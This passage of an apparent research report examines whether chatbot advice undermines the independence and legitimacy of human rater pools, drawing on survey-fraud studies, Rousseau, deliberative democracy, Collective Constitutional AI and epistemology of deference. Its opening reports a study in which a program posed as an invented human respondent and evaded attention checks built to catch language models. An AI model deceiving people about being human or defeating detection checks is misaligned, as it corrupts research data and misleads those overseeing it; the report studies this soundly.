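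More recently, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that completes surveys on its own while staying in character as an invented respondent (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. The experiment shows that a program can evade these checks, but Westwood acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured how widespread the problem is.

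Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood treats several different cases as one: a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a program that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and a program that keeps up an account on a survey platform for months without being noticed. The last is much harder to build. The distinction matters for representativeness because a fully automated respondent has no views to represent, so the developer should remove it. A rater who took a chatbot's advice does have views, and whether the developer should count them as they stand depends on the developer's target.

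Fully automated respondents seem to be rare on most platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the survey company Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. This is a reasonable worry, since Prolific's own platform was one of those tested. But the result is consistent with Westwood's own work, which showed only that fully automated respondents could exist.

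Estimates of how many people get help from AI vary much more:

- Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked participants directly, and about 34% reported using AI for open-ended questions.
- Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, saw signs of it, such as copying and pasting, in up to 45% of submissions. People also copy and paste for other reasons, so this is an upper bound.
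- In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 with the length of their answers. About 9% had apparently not typed their own, despite measures to deter them.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. In a further group of 50 on Prolific whom they had asked not to use AI, they found none.

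The platform evidently matters a lot. But all these studies concern written answers, and most of the detection methods look for pasted text. Those methods would miss a rater who reads a chatbot's opinion about the uncle and then clicks "agree".

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, avoided this problem by examining workers' conversations with ChatGPT. They collected ChatGPT histories and Prolific work records from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They looked for messages sent during a study and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. In a human check of 100 submissions, the human and model judgments matched on 88.

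Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once. But help from ChatGPT appeared in only 7,100 of their 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the rate didn't detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About 55% of the assisted submissions included help with subjective or personal answers, such as attitudes and evaluations, and 53% included help with ratings, multiple-choice questions and other fixed-form answers. Prolific's own detector checks only open-ended questions. Workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that were known to have broken an explicit ban on AI and had a known payment decision.

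If these figures carried over to the promise case, help during the task would hardly matter. With 1% of ratings assisted, the percentage of yeses could change by at most 1 point, even if the chatbot reversed all of the assisted ratings. The effect could be larger for a developer that relies on a small team for thousands of ratings, because the team might happen to include one of the heavy users. The 1% could also be too low, since the researchers saw only ChatGPT use and 76.5% of the workers used other AI services more than once a month. Or it could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the researchers selected regular ChatGPT users. And a worker who rates chatbot answers all day for a company may behave differently from one who takes part in varied academic studies.

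This is compatible with Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing reported seeing AI use in their data. A researcher who has run several studies with hundreds of participants may well come across a few assisted answers even when 99% are unassisted, so we can infer little about how common AI use is from the number of researchers who have seen it.

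### Moral exposure before the task

The third route discussed earlier, advice a rater received before the task, looks more important in light of Sehgal and colleagues' results. They asked 500 Prolific workers, drawn from a larger sample not selected for AI use, how often they used ChatGPT. About 63% said at least weekly and 32% at least daily.

The public uses AI less. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 US adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily. In YouGov's survey, 39% used AI tools of any kind at least weekly. The gap in weekly use is therefore about 24 points. If we treated weekly use as exposure and kept the assumed shift of 10 points, the bias would be 2.4 points, which is smaller than in the worked example but still larger than the standard error for 1,000 raters.

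This comparison is rough. The 500 workers came from a survey in which more than two thirds of respondents lived in the UK, while the surveys of the public covered the United States. The questions also differed. Above all, weekly use doesn't measure exposure to AI on moral questions, since someone who uses ChatGPT every day to fix spreadsheets may never have asked it whether to keep a promise.

Surveys that ask about particular uses give much lower and more varied figures. In YouGov's survey, 25% had ever used AI for advice on a personal matter. Pew found that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports about twice that share among adults under 30. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, put the share with personal, emotional or social queries at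 27%, but this category included entertainment and romantic chats. Exposure on a single topic can be lower still. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults used chatbots for this information.

The closest thing to a count of moral conversations comes from Anthropic, which examined roughly 639,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sorted these into nine domains, including ethics, and over three quarters fell into four of the domains. Even an exact figure for ethics would understate moral advice, because a question about whether to report a colleague might count as a career question, and one about an uncle as a relationship question. The figures also cover only people who use Claude.

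Nobody appears to have measured moral exposure among raters or in a general population. Sehgal and colleagues recorded help with subjective answers, but this category combines moral judgments with product preferences and personal stories. The average shift is just as uncertain, because the experiments on moral advice described earlier measured the effect of one short piece of advice, not months of conversations about people's own lives.

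For moral questions, no quantity in the bias formula has been measured, and even the direction of the exposure gap is a guess. Raters use chatbots more than the public does, so they have plausibly also taken more moral advice from them. But if raters use chatbots mostly for work, they may have taken only as much moral advice from them as everyone else, and the pool would then represent current views as well as it would have without AI.

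## What independence does for legitimacy

A rater pool can match the public's views exactly and still give people no good reason to accept what the developer does with the ratings. Suppose the chatbot advises the user to break her promise, she does, and her uncle complains. The developer replies that it asked 1,000 people and 600 of them agreed with the advice. The uncle may think the 600 are wrong but still accept that the developer had to settle the question somehow and did so fairly. He would have less reason to accept that if he learned that many of the 600 had copied their answers from the developer's previous chatbot.

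A legitimate procedure gives people a reason to accept its result. Jury theorems offer one such reason, that the majority is probably right, but it applies only if there is a right answer. Proceduralists look for the reason in the procedure itself, for example in whether it treats everyone as an equal. They can therefore ask whether a procedure loses its legitimacy when the raters aren't independent, without assuming that moral questions have correct answers.

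### Rousseau on factions

The best-known argument for having citizens judge independently comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he distinguishes the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the sum of everyone's private wishes. If well-informed citizens voted without communicating, he argues, their small differences would add up to the general will. Factions prevent this because their members vote alike, so there are in effect only as many votes as factions. If one faction outgrows all the others, a single private opinion wins.

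Raters who copy a popular chatbot could form such a faction without meaning to. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 raters copy a chatbot's answer of no, while the other 800 split 60 to 40 in favour of breaking the promise. The result is 480 yes and 520 no, so one chatbot's answer is counted 200 times and reverses the majority.

Rousseau's argument is partly about accuracy, because he thinks factions deceive people about what is good for them. That part doesn't help someone who thinks there is no correct answer, but his complaint about the number of votes doesn't depend on there being one. The developer told the uncle that it had consulted 1,000 people, when it had consulted 800 people and one chatbot with 200 votes.

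Other republican thinkers were less worried. According to *Unity and Faction in the Republican Tradition*, Machiavelli welcomed division, and Madison considered factions dangerous but unavoidable. Rousseau himself proposed, as a second-best option, that a state that must have factions should have as many as possible and keep them roughly equal.

### Equal influence

Every rater has one vote, but equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) describes the view that legitimacy comes from deliberation in which each person has "an effectively equal say". In the weighted model of advice, with w = 0.3, a 10-point change in one rater's own view moves the average of 1,000 ratings by 0.007 points. If all the raters use the same chatbot, a 10-point change in its advice moves the average by 3 points. The company that makes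 the chatbot therefore has about 430 times as much influence on the result as any one rater.

This inequality arises because everyone asks the same adviser. Taking advice doesn't cause it by itself. If each rater asked a different friend and gave the friend's view the same weight, no friend would have even half as much influence as a rater.

One objection is that unequal influence is often harmless. In the earlier example of an online discussion, someone pointed out that the uncle had probably turned down other offers of help, and several hundred raters changed their minds. She had far more influence than anyone else, but she wronged nobody, because anyone could have made the point or argued against it. Equal influence also can't be all that legitimacy requires, since people have equal influence over a coin toss only because none of them can affect the result.

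This objection succeeds against a demand for equal influence on the result, but it is weaker against a demand for an equal opportunity to influence others. A rater who thinks the chatbot's argument is bad can tell the chatbot, but the other raters won't hear her, whereas the company can change the advice they all receive by retraining the model.

### Circularity

The problem is worse if the chatbot advising the raters was made by the developer that collects their ratings. In the weighted model, advice at 20 on the scale left about 650 of the 1,000 raters in favour of keeping the promise, while advice at 80 would have left about 810 in favour of breaking it. Either way, the developer could truthfully report that most raters agree with its chatbot. That agreement gives the uncle little reason to accept the advice, because most raters would have agreed with the opposite advice too.

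Developers cite public input as a source of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company's public feedback mechanisms help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how its behaviour takes shape. To the extent that OpenAI's models formed the opinions it collects, some of that control lies with the models instead of with people.

How long this influence lasts depends on whether raters' own views change. The developer might train each new chatbot to recommend the raters' latest average. If the raters' own views stay at 55 and the first chatbot recommends 20, its influence soon fades, and the average rating is 44.5 in the first round, 51.9 in the second and 54.1 in the third. But if the raters adopt 44.5 as their own view after the first round, the next chatbot recommends 44.5, which they already believe. The average then stays there permanently, and someone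 who later checked the chatbot against the public would find perfect agreement.

The circularity of a developer shaping its own raters' opinions is a matter of degree. Governments also shape the opinions of the people who later vote for them, through schools and official announcements, and this doesn't make elections worthless. But voters also hear from opposition parties and newspapers, and they can remove the government. Circularity does the most damage when raters have no other source to compare with the developer's, and no power over the developer if they come to think it misled them.

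### Why isolation is the wrong ideal

Nobody meets Rousseau's standard that each citizen should "think only his own thoughts", if it is taken literally. The raters learned what a promise is from parents, teachers and friends, and many learned it from the same religious texts. If legitimacy required people to form their opinions without learning from others, no election would ever have been legitimate.

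Deliberative democrats go further and hold that decisions get their legitimacy from the right kind of influence. Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their wills, not from the wills they had beforehand. Peter, in *Deliberative democracy*, quotes Joshua Cohen's early definition of the ideal, an association whose members justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". Jürgen Habermas held that the "forceless force of the better argument" should prevail, a phrase Herzog (2026) recalls in *Habermas, democratic discourse, and class*.

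If these theorists are right, a developer gains little legitimacy by asking 1,000 people to answer in separate rooms. The uncle could object that none of them had heard his side. He would have a better reason to accept the result if a smaller majority had heard his side and answered it.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about what democracy is for. Nino, in *The constitution of deliberative democracy*, asks whether democracy is valuable because it can transform people's preferences or because it leaves them untouched. Someone who thinks preferences should be left untouched will see any AI advice as interference with the ratings, while someone who values their transformation will want to know what kind of transformation took place.

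That question keeps the deliberative view from justifying whatever a chatbot does. In a passage posted as *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen argues that gross inequalities of power undermine confidence that reasoning will decide the outcome, and that parties who can easily leave are unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning together. His example is a firm that can move its investments elsewhere instead of accepting labour standards. A developer that can ignore its raters is in a similar position.

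A chatbot may also be unable to take part in an exchange of reasons at all. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that on Habermas's theory it can't, because it adapts to what users write without reflecting on its own norms and changing its conduct accordingly. This is a good reason not to count the chatbot as a participant, but its arguments can still be worth considering, since a rater can assess the point about the uncle's other offers regardless of its source.

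Lafont's *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* describes an ideal of self-rule in which people must author the laws they live under, not just benefit from them. Raters who defer to the chatbot and copy its good advice might help produce a better chatbot, but they wouldn't have authored its rules.

The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. The deliberative argument requires independent judgment but not statistical independence. Rousseau's followers can take the same position if, as Estlund reads him, Rousseau saw the problem as deference rather than communication.

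### Conditions that both sides could accept

The developer should disclose which AI systems its raters used and where its own models entered the process. Even if disclosure doesn't weaken the AI systems' influence, it lets the uncle or a journalist judge how much weight to give the 600 votes.

Manin (2017) argues that organisers should present contrary opinions, not just allow them. He thinks this improves decisions, and that arguing for and against a proposal treats the minority with respect. The second reason holds even if there is no correct answer to find. Rousseau's followers can also accept that citizens need access to opposing reasons, because he required them to have adequate information.

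Raters should be able to disagree with the advice, and with one another, without losing work. OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT for agreement with the developer, but developers should not do this when raters are meant to represent the public. Raters who disagree also need a way to record their objections, because a ranking of the available answers may not show them.

Raters should not all rely on a single unaccountable source. Rousseau's advice to have many factions of equal size suggests exposing raters to several advisers. Chatbots from several companies may not be different enough to serve this purpose, since models in Kohli's tests often made the same mistakes. Raters could instead share one source that is answerable to people who disagree with each other. Deliberative polls do this when a divided committee approves the briefing. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When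 is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, a benchmark that uses such polls as its standard for acceptable AI influence on people's views.

A pool could meet all four conditions and still produce highly correlated ratings. The two sides would still disagree about whether to use raters' views from before or after they heard the arguments, but a developer could report both.

### Collective Constitutional AI

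Constitutional AI trains a model to judge and revise its own answers according to a list of principles, which the developer usually writes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Anthropic that used a list drawn up from public input instead.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of the statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals irrelevant to training.

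The researchers then divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the threshold of 0.723. A statement that only one group likes scores far lower. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but this is only partly fair, because either group could block a statement that most participants supported. Smaller minorities had much less protection. If 100 of 1,000 participants, spread evenly across the two groups, rejected a statement that everyone else agreed with, it would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass easily.

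Participants read one another's proposals but didn't discuss them, and Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation could have produced "a more reflective public voice". Anthropic influenced the process mainly through the agenda. Seven of the 21 statements the researchers posted to start the process came from the company's existing constitution. The researchers think this made little difference, since only the first few voters were likely to see the initial statements. They also set the threshold so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as Anthropic's did. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped.

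This overlap doesn't show circularity, because people who have never heard of Anthropic may also want a chatbot to be honest. The half that differed, including a greater emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, is evidence that the public's constitution didn't simply repeat the company's.

A bigger concern is that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. They cite a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screen may have excluded a large share of the public. The uncle could easily have been excluded, although the model's advice would affect him. People familiar with chatbots today have often taken advice from them, so a developer that repeated the screen now would also be selecting for AI exposure.

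It is also uncertain how closely the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers still had to investigate it. Indirect evidence comes from comparing the model with one trained on Anthropic's principles. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also reproduced Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. That result counts against the model's representativeness but not clearly against its legitimacy, since participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared their politics.

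Huang and colleagues write that they don't take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy". The exercise does well on disclosure because they published the data and listed their own choices.

### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec itself. OpenAI generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

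Its researchers then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model analyzed the disagreements, wrote proposals and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

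The participants may well have judged independently of one another, but models from one company, OpenAI, supplied the answers they judged, interpreted the rules, and drafted or checked the changes. If those models shared a leaning that participants disliked, all four answers might reflect it, and participants could object only in their written comments.

The 80% agreement is also partly circular. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from people's approval of what the Spec says.

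OpenAI lists "legitimacy concerns" among the survey's limitations, because people may find a process with many automated parts hard to interpret. It also says it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. Doing so would have taken fairly little effort and given participants a say in how the company understood their views.

Even perfect independence among the participants wouldn't have settled who had the authority to implement proposed changes, a question that *Living constitutions* (2026) raises. Here OpenAI had that authority, and it said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-level rules. It had some good reasons to keep the final decision. For example, participants judging single conversations couldn't see the risk that a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. But keeping the decision also left OpenAI with the easy exit that Cohen describes.

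*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control depends on who participates at which stage, which decisions are open to input, and how input affects the outcome. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods of alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did promise to change its Spec, though the public had no way to enforce the promise.

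*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) suggests a better use for such results. It compares AI-generated summaries of public opinion to compasses, because the summaries should help people work out what they want without dictating the decision. On this view, OpenAI should have returned its results to the participants so they could reconsider their rankings in light of other people's reasons.

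### An AI mediator inside the deliberation

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that mediates between members of a small group who never communicate directly. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the leading statements to the group. Members rank these, criticise the winner, and receive revised statements to rank again.

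*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that, across experiments with 5,734 participants, just over 56% preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided after the process, but groups whose members only saw one another's opinions were not.

The second result shows why convergence is hard to interpret. The mediator's statement is a common cause of the members' later views, and without it they didn't converge. The statement may have explained each side's reasons better than the members had, so that they understood one another for the first time. Or they may have moved towards it because it looked like a neutral summary. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the second possibility in a reply to the study. They argued that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood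 design choices such as its ranking method, and called for research on how this perception affects outcomes.

Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The self-reports are weak evidence that the mediator didn't sway people, given how badly people judged the influence of advice in the trolley experiment. The statistical test is better evidence, but in a sample that matched the UK population, separate groups still shifted in the same direction on some topics. This could have happened because good arguments tend to persuade people in every group, or because the mediator had a leaning that affected all the groups. If the second explanation is right and a developer used one mediator for 200 groups of five raters, the same leaning would influence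 all 200 discussions, so their results would not be fully independent.

The two conceptions of legitimacy also differ on the treatment of minorities. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minorities more than proportional weight. A strict believer in equal influence should object. A deliberative democrat could reply that the minority had more to criticise, and that answering criticism is the purpose of a second round.

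Other critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to the wider hope that technology will repair democracy. *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) reports that Habermas thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory, and that their employer, Google DeepMind, said it did not intend to use his name in future.

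In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system's developers reply that common ground can include a clear statement of what a group disagrees about. They also propose showing participants the rankings the model predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes. Both changes would help with dissent and disclosure. The second seems especially valuable, because without it the system can misstate someone's view and count her predicted approval as a vote. But the essay doesn't settle who should train and run such a system, so the worry about a single unaccountable source remains.

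People may also refuse to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that respondents didn't see any output from such a system, so some might change their minds after trying one. If they don't, an AI mediator would lose many of the participants most likely to notice and challenge its influence, and the absent sceptics would have little reason to accept what the rest agreed.

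## The difference between being persuaded by reasons and deferring to an adviser

When people converge on an AI mediator's statement, they may have found its reasons good, or they may have trusted it because it looked neutral. Their final ratings can be the same either way, but the two cases differ in what people would have believed if the advice had been different.

### What the rater would have believed otherwise

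Suppose a rater in the promise case starts at 60 on the scale from 0 to 100, mildly in favour of breaking the promise. A chatbot recommends keeping it because the uncle has probably turned down other offers of help, and she moves to 48. To find out why she moved, we can ask what she would have done in two other situations:

- The chatbot mentions the other offers but recommends nothing.
- The chatbot makes the same recommendation but gives a bad reason for it, or no reason.

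The reason persuaded her if she would have changed her mind only after reading about the other offers, but she deferred if she would have changed it only after reading the recommendation, whatever reason came with it.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates the difference with two examples. If a physicist tells you that matter has more than four phases, you believe it because physicists know about such things. If a friend points out that the downhill mountain bike you want would be slow and uncomfortable on your flat, paved commute, you can see for yourself that she is right, even if you don't trust her.

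Philosophers speak of partial deference when both the reason and the recommendation influence the rater. Suppose she moved from 60 to 48, and the reason alone would have moved her to 52 and the recommendation alone to 56. Then 8 of the 12 points came from the reason and 4 from deference. Real cases may not divide so neatly. The reason might seem weightier to her because the chatbot endorsed it, so the two together move her further than the sum of their separate effects. Or either alone might have moved her all the way to 48. Removing only the recommendation would then change nothing, and someone who tried only that would wrongly conclude that she wasn't inclined to defer.

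Philosophers disagree about how much of a person's own thinking the recommendation must displace before she counts as deferring. Linda Zagzebski, building on Joseph Raz's work on political authority, holds that an authority's word replaces your own reasons, as a red light settles whether you stop even if you are in a hurry. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this model and argues that we should treat experts as advisers, weighing their word along with our other evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. In this report, both count as deference if the recommendation itself carries considerable weight, though deference on Lackey's model would usually be partial.

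Even complete deference can involve thought. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) describes it as treating an adviser as a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. A rater who knows that the uncle has already hired movers might work out what the chatbot would have recommended if it had been told. She supplies a fact but relies on the chatbot's judgment of what the fact implies.

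Conversely, a rater can defer on a factual question and still make her own moral judgment. If the chatbot says that removal firms charge double at short notice, she may take the figure on trust but decide for herself whether it makes breaking the promise worse.

A harder case is a rater who changes her judgment because the argument is polished. She doesn't follow it closely, but she takes its fluency as a sign that the chatbot knows what it is talking about. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this indirect argumentative justification, in which a listener infers from how well someone argues that they are probably an expert, and so probably right. This is still deference, even though a clumsier argument would not have changed her judgment. A rater may also check a reply for obvious nonsense and accept any recommendation that passes, which is how Landes and colleagues think their participants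 treated AI moral advice. To distinguish persuasion from these kinds of deference, we have to ask whether the rater would also have accepted a worse reason that looked equally competent.

### Shared reasons also correlate ratings

A developer can't detect deference from unusually high correlation among ratings, because shared reasons also make ratings correlate when each rater judges for herself, as in the earlier online discussion.

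Suppose a chatbot gives every rater the same reply, which has a 50% chance of mentioning the uncle's other offers. As in the newspaper example, raters say yes to breaking the promise 40% of the time if they read about the offers and 80% of the time if they don't.

Now suppose the chatbot gives only a verdict, which is equally likely to go either way, and raters defer to it just often enough to produce the same 40% and 80%. The correlation and the effective number of raters are the same as before, but only the raters in the first pool weighed something new, a consideration that most of them had missed.

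### When agreement with a shared adviser is evidence

Whether the raters' agreement still supports their shared view is a separate question. Philosophers have debated it mostly for factual matters, so we will assume for now that the promise question has a correct answer.

Goldman asks whether a novice should side with the greater number of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers give the novice no more reason to believe something than the guru alone does, just as a rumour is no more credible when you hear it from four people who all got it from the same source.

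His argument uses a likelihood ratio, the probability of some evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. When you learn the evidence, you multiply the odds on the claim by this ratio. If you already know what the adviser said, the ratio for one follower's agreement is

probability that she agrees if the adviser is right / probability that she agrees if the adviser is wrong

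If a follower always agrees with the guru, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/1, so it leaves the odds that he is right unchanged. The same is true if she agrees 80% of the time, as long as she agrees equally often when he is right and when he is wrong. Goldman calls both kinds of follower non-discriminating reflectors.

Suppose "keep the promise" and "break it" are equally likely to be correct at the outset, and a chatbot that is right 70% of the time says "keep". The odds that this is correct are 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. Ten raters then consult the chatbot, and all ten agree with it. If each rater agrees 80% of the time when the chatbot is right but only 60% when it is wrong, and they make their mistakes separately, the odds become

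(0.7/0.3) × (0.8/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 41

or 41 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The table compares this with other kinds of follower.

| Followers | Each agrees if the chatbot is right | Each agrees if it is wrong | Probability that it is right, once all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copy | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Often agree, regardless of merit | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Check the reasons, with the same blind spots | 80% | 60% | 76% |
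| Check the reasons, with separate blind spots | 80% | 60% | 98% |

Followers with the same blind spots all notice a mistake or all miss it, so their ten checks provide only as much evidence as one. Even when followers have separate blind spots, a majority can be poor evidence. If seven of the ten agree, the probability that the chatbot is right is about 69%, slightly lower than before anyone checked. On average, eight would agree if the chatbot were right and six if it were wrong, so seven agreements are almost uninformative.

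Goldman allows that a follower can add evidence even when her belief came partly from the adviser. She might listen to the adviser's reasons, think of objections the adviser never considered, and find that the objections fail. Her agreement can then be informative because she might have rejected a bad argument.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea, but says that Goldman's formal argument rests on an "illegitimate assumption" and that his principle about followers isn't true in general. Coady develops this reply in a later book, according to Alexandra's (2014) review, *What to Believe Now*. Followers may have what Coady calls meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who knows a subject. Climate scientists who accept a colleague's findings without checking them still chose to believe her rather than a sceptic, and they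 are good at telling which of their colleagues to believe. Their agreement is therefore evidence even if each of them only reflects her view.

This reply is persuasive for climate science but helps less with moral raters. Many people probably use a particular chatbot because it is free or was already on their phone, which is no evidence of good moral judgment. Meta-expertise would also be hard to establish because, as the philosopher Sarah McGrath points out, we have no independent check on who the moral experts are. Coady himself denies that there are any, because morality is "too vast and amorphous" for anyone to know much more of it than most people do. Alexandra objects that the same could be said of history or law, which certainly have experts. Even if moral experts exist, raters would need some way to recognise them.

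Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses an example to explain another challenge, which Jennifer Lackey raised in 2013. You are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have both written another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems obvious that you should count one opinion for each answer. Lackey replies that this depends on how Chad copied. If he relied on Beth autonomously, by checking her answer or at least considering whether she was reliable, his agreement does add something. If he merely parroted her, his belief was irrational, and that is enough reason to ignore it. Either way, she thinks, we don't need a general rule that dependent opinions don't count.

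Barnett defends such a rule. In his view, an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from opinions you already knew. This explains Lackey's cases without giving up the rule. If Chad double-checks Beth's answers but never changes them, his agreement adds nothing, despite his effort. Suppose instead that Beth is right five times in six, and Chad catches half of her mistakes without changing any correct answers. When they agree, the probability that the answer is correct is 10/11, or about 91%. That falls between the 83% for Beth alone and the 96% for two equally reliable students who worked separately and agreed.

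Barnett also distinguishes Chad's vetting of Beth from his copying of her answers, two pieces of evidence that are easy to confuse in Coady's reply. If Chad vetted Beth and found her reliable, you have reason to trust her answers more, even if he is ill and misses the exam. If he does take the exam and copies one of her answers, you learn nothing further. By the same reasoning, a developer might raise its confidence in a chatbot above 70% after learning that ten competent raters had vetted it, but shouldn't raise that confidence again each time they repeat what the chatbot says.

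Barnett's rule also covers people who never copy anyone. Suppose millions of people identify a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. If they all say a chicken is male, you should be 90% confident, exactly as if only one of them had looked. Raters who learned the same principle about promises from chatbots months ago could be in a similar position, even if each now applies it to the uncle without help. Real people misapply principles, so their agreement would still be a little evidence that they applied this one correctly, but hardly any evidence that the principle itself is right.

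When an argument has persuaded someone, Barnett would ask how likely she was to accept a good argument from that source and how likely she was to accept a bad one. If she would have accepted either, her agreement adds little evidence. This is close to the question that separated persuasion from deference, so the same facts about a rater largely determine both how she reached her view and how much evidence her agreement adds. Because a chatbot can write a fluent case for almost anything, people may accept bad arguments from it unusually often.

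### Why deferring on moral questions seems worse

It seems strange to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor says so, though nobody finds it strange to believe a physicist about phases of matter.

Alison Hills argues that someone who defers may come to know that an act is wrong without understanding why. Understanding, for Hills, includes being able to explain the reason in your own words and apply it to a similar case. Suppose a user has promised to help her uncle move, then learns that two neighbours have offered to move his furniture. If she understands why she should keep her promise, she will see that part of the reason is gone, but if she knows only the verdict, she won't know whether it still holds. Hills thinks understanding also matters because we should do the right thing for the right reasons and be able to justify ourselves to other people.

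Robert Howell's objection concerns character. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions. Someone who followed it might do the right thing every time without being generous or honest, because the answers wouldn't be connected to her feelings, her motives or the rest of her beliefs. Relying on the app might also keep her from developing those virtues.

Alexandra adds that if you take a wiser friend's advice on a hard moral choice and it turns out badly, people hold you responsible, not your friend. Alexandra suggests that we may do this to make sure people think about important choices, or because we expect every ordinary adult to be a competent moral judge.

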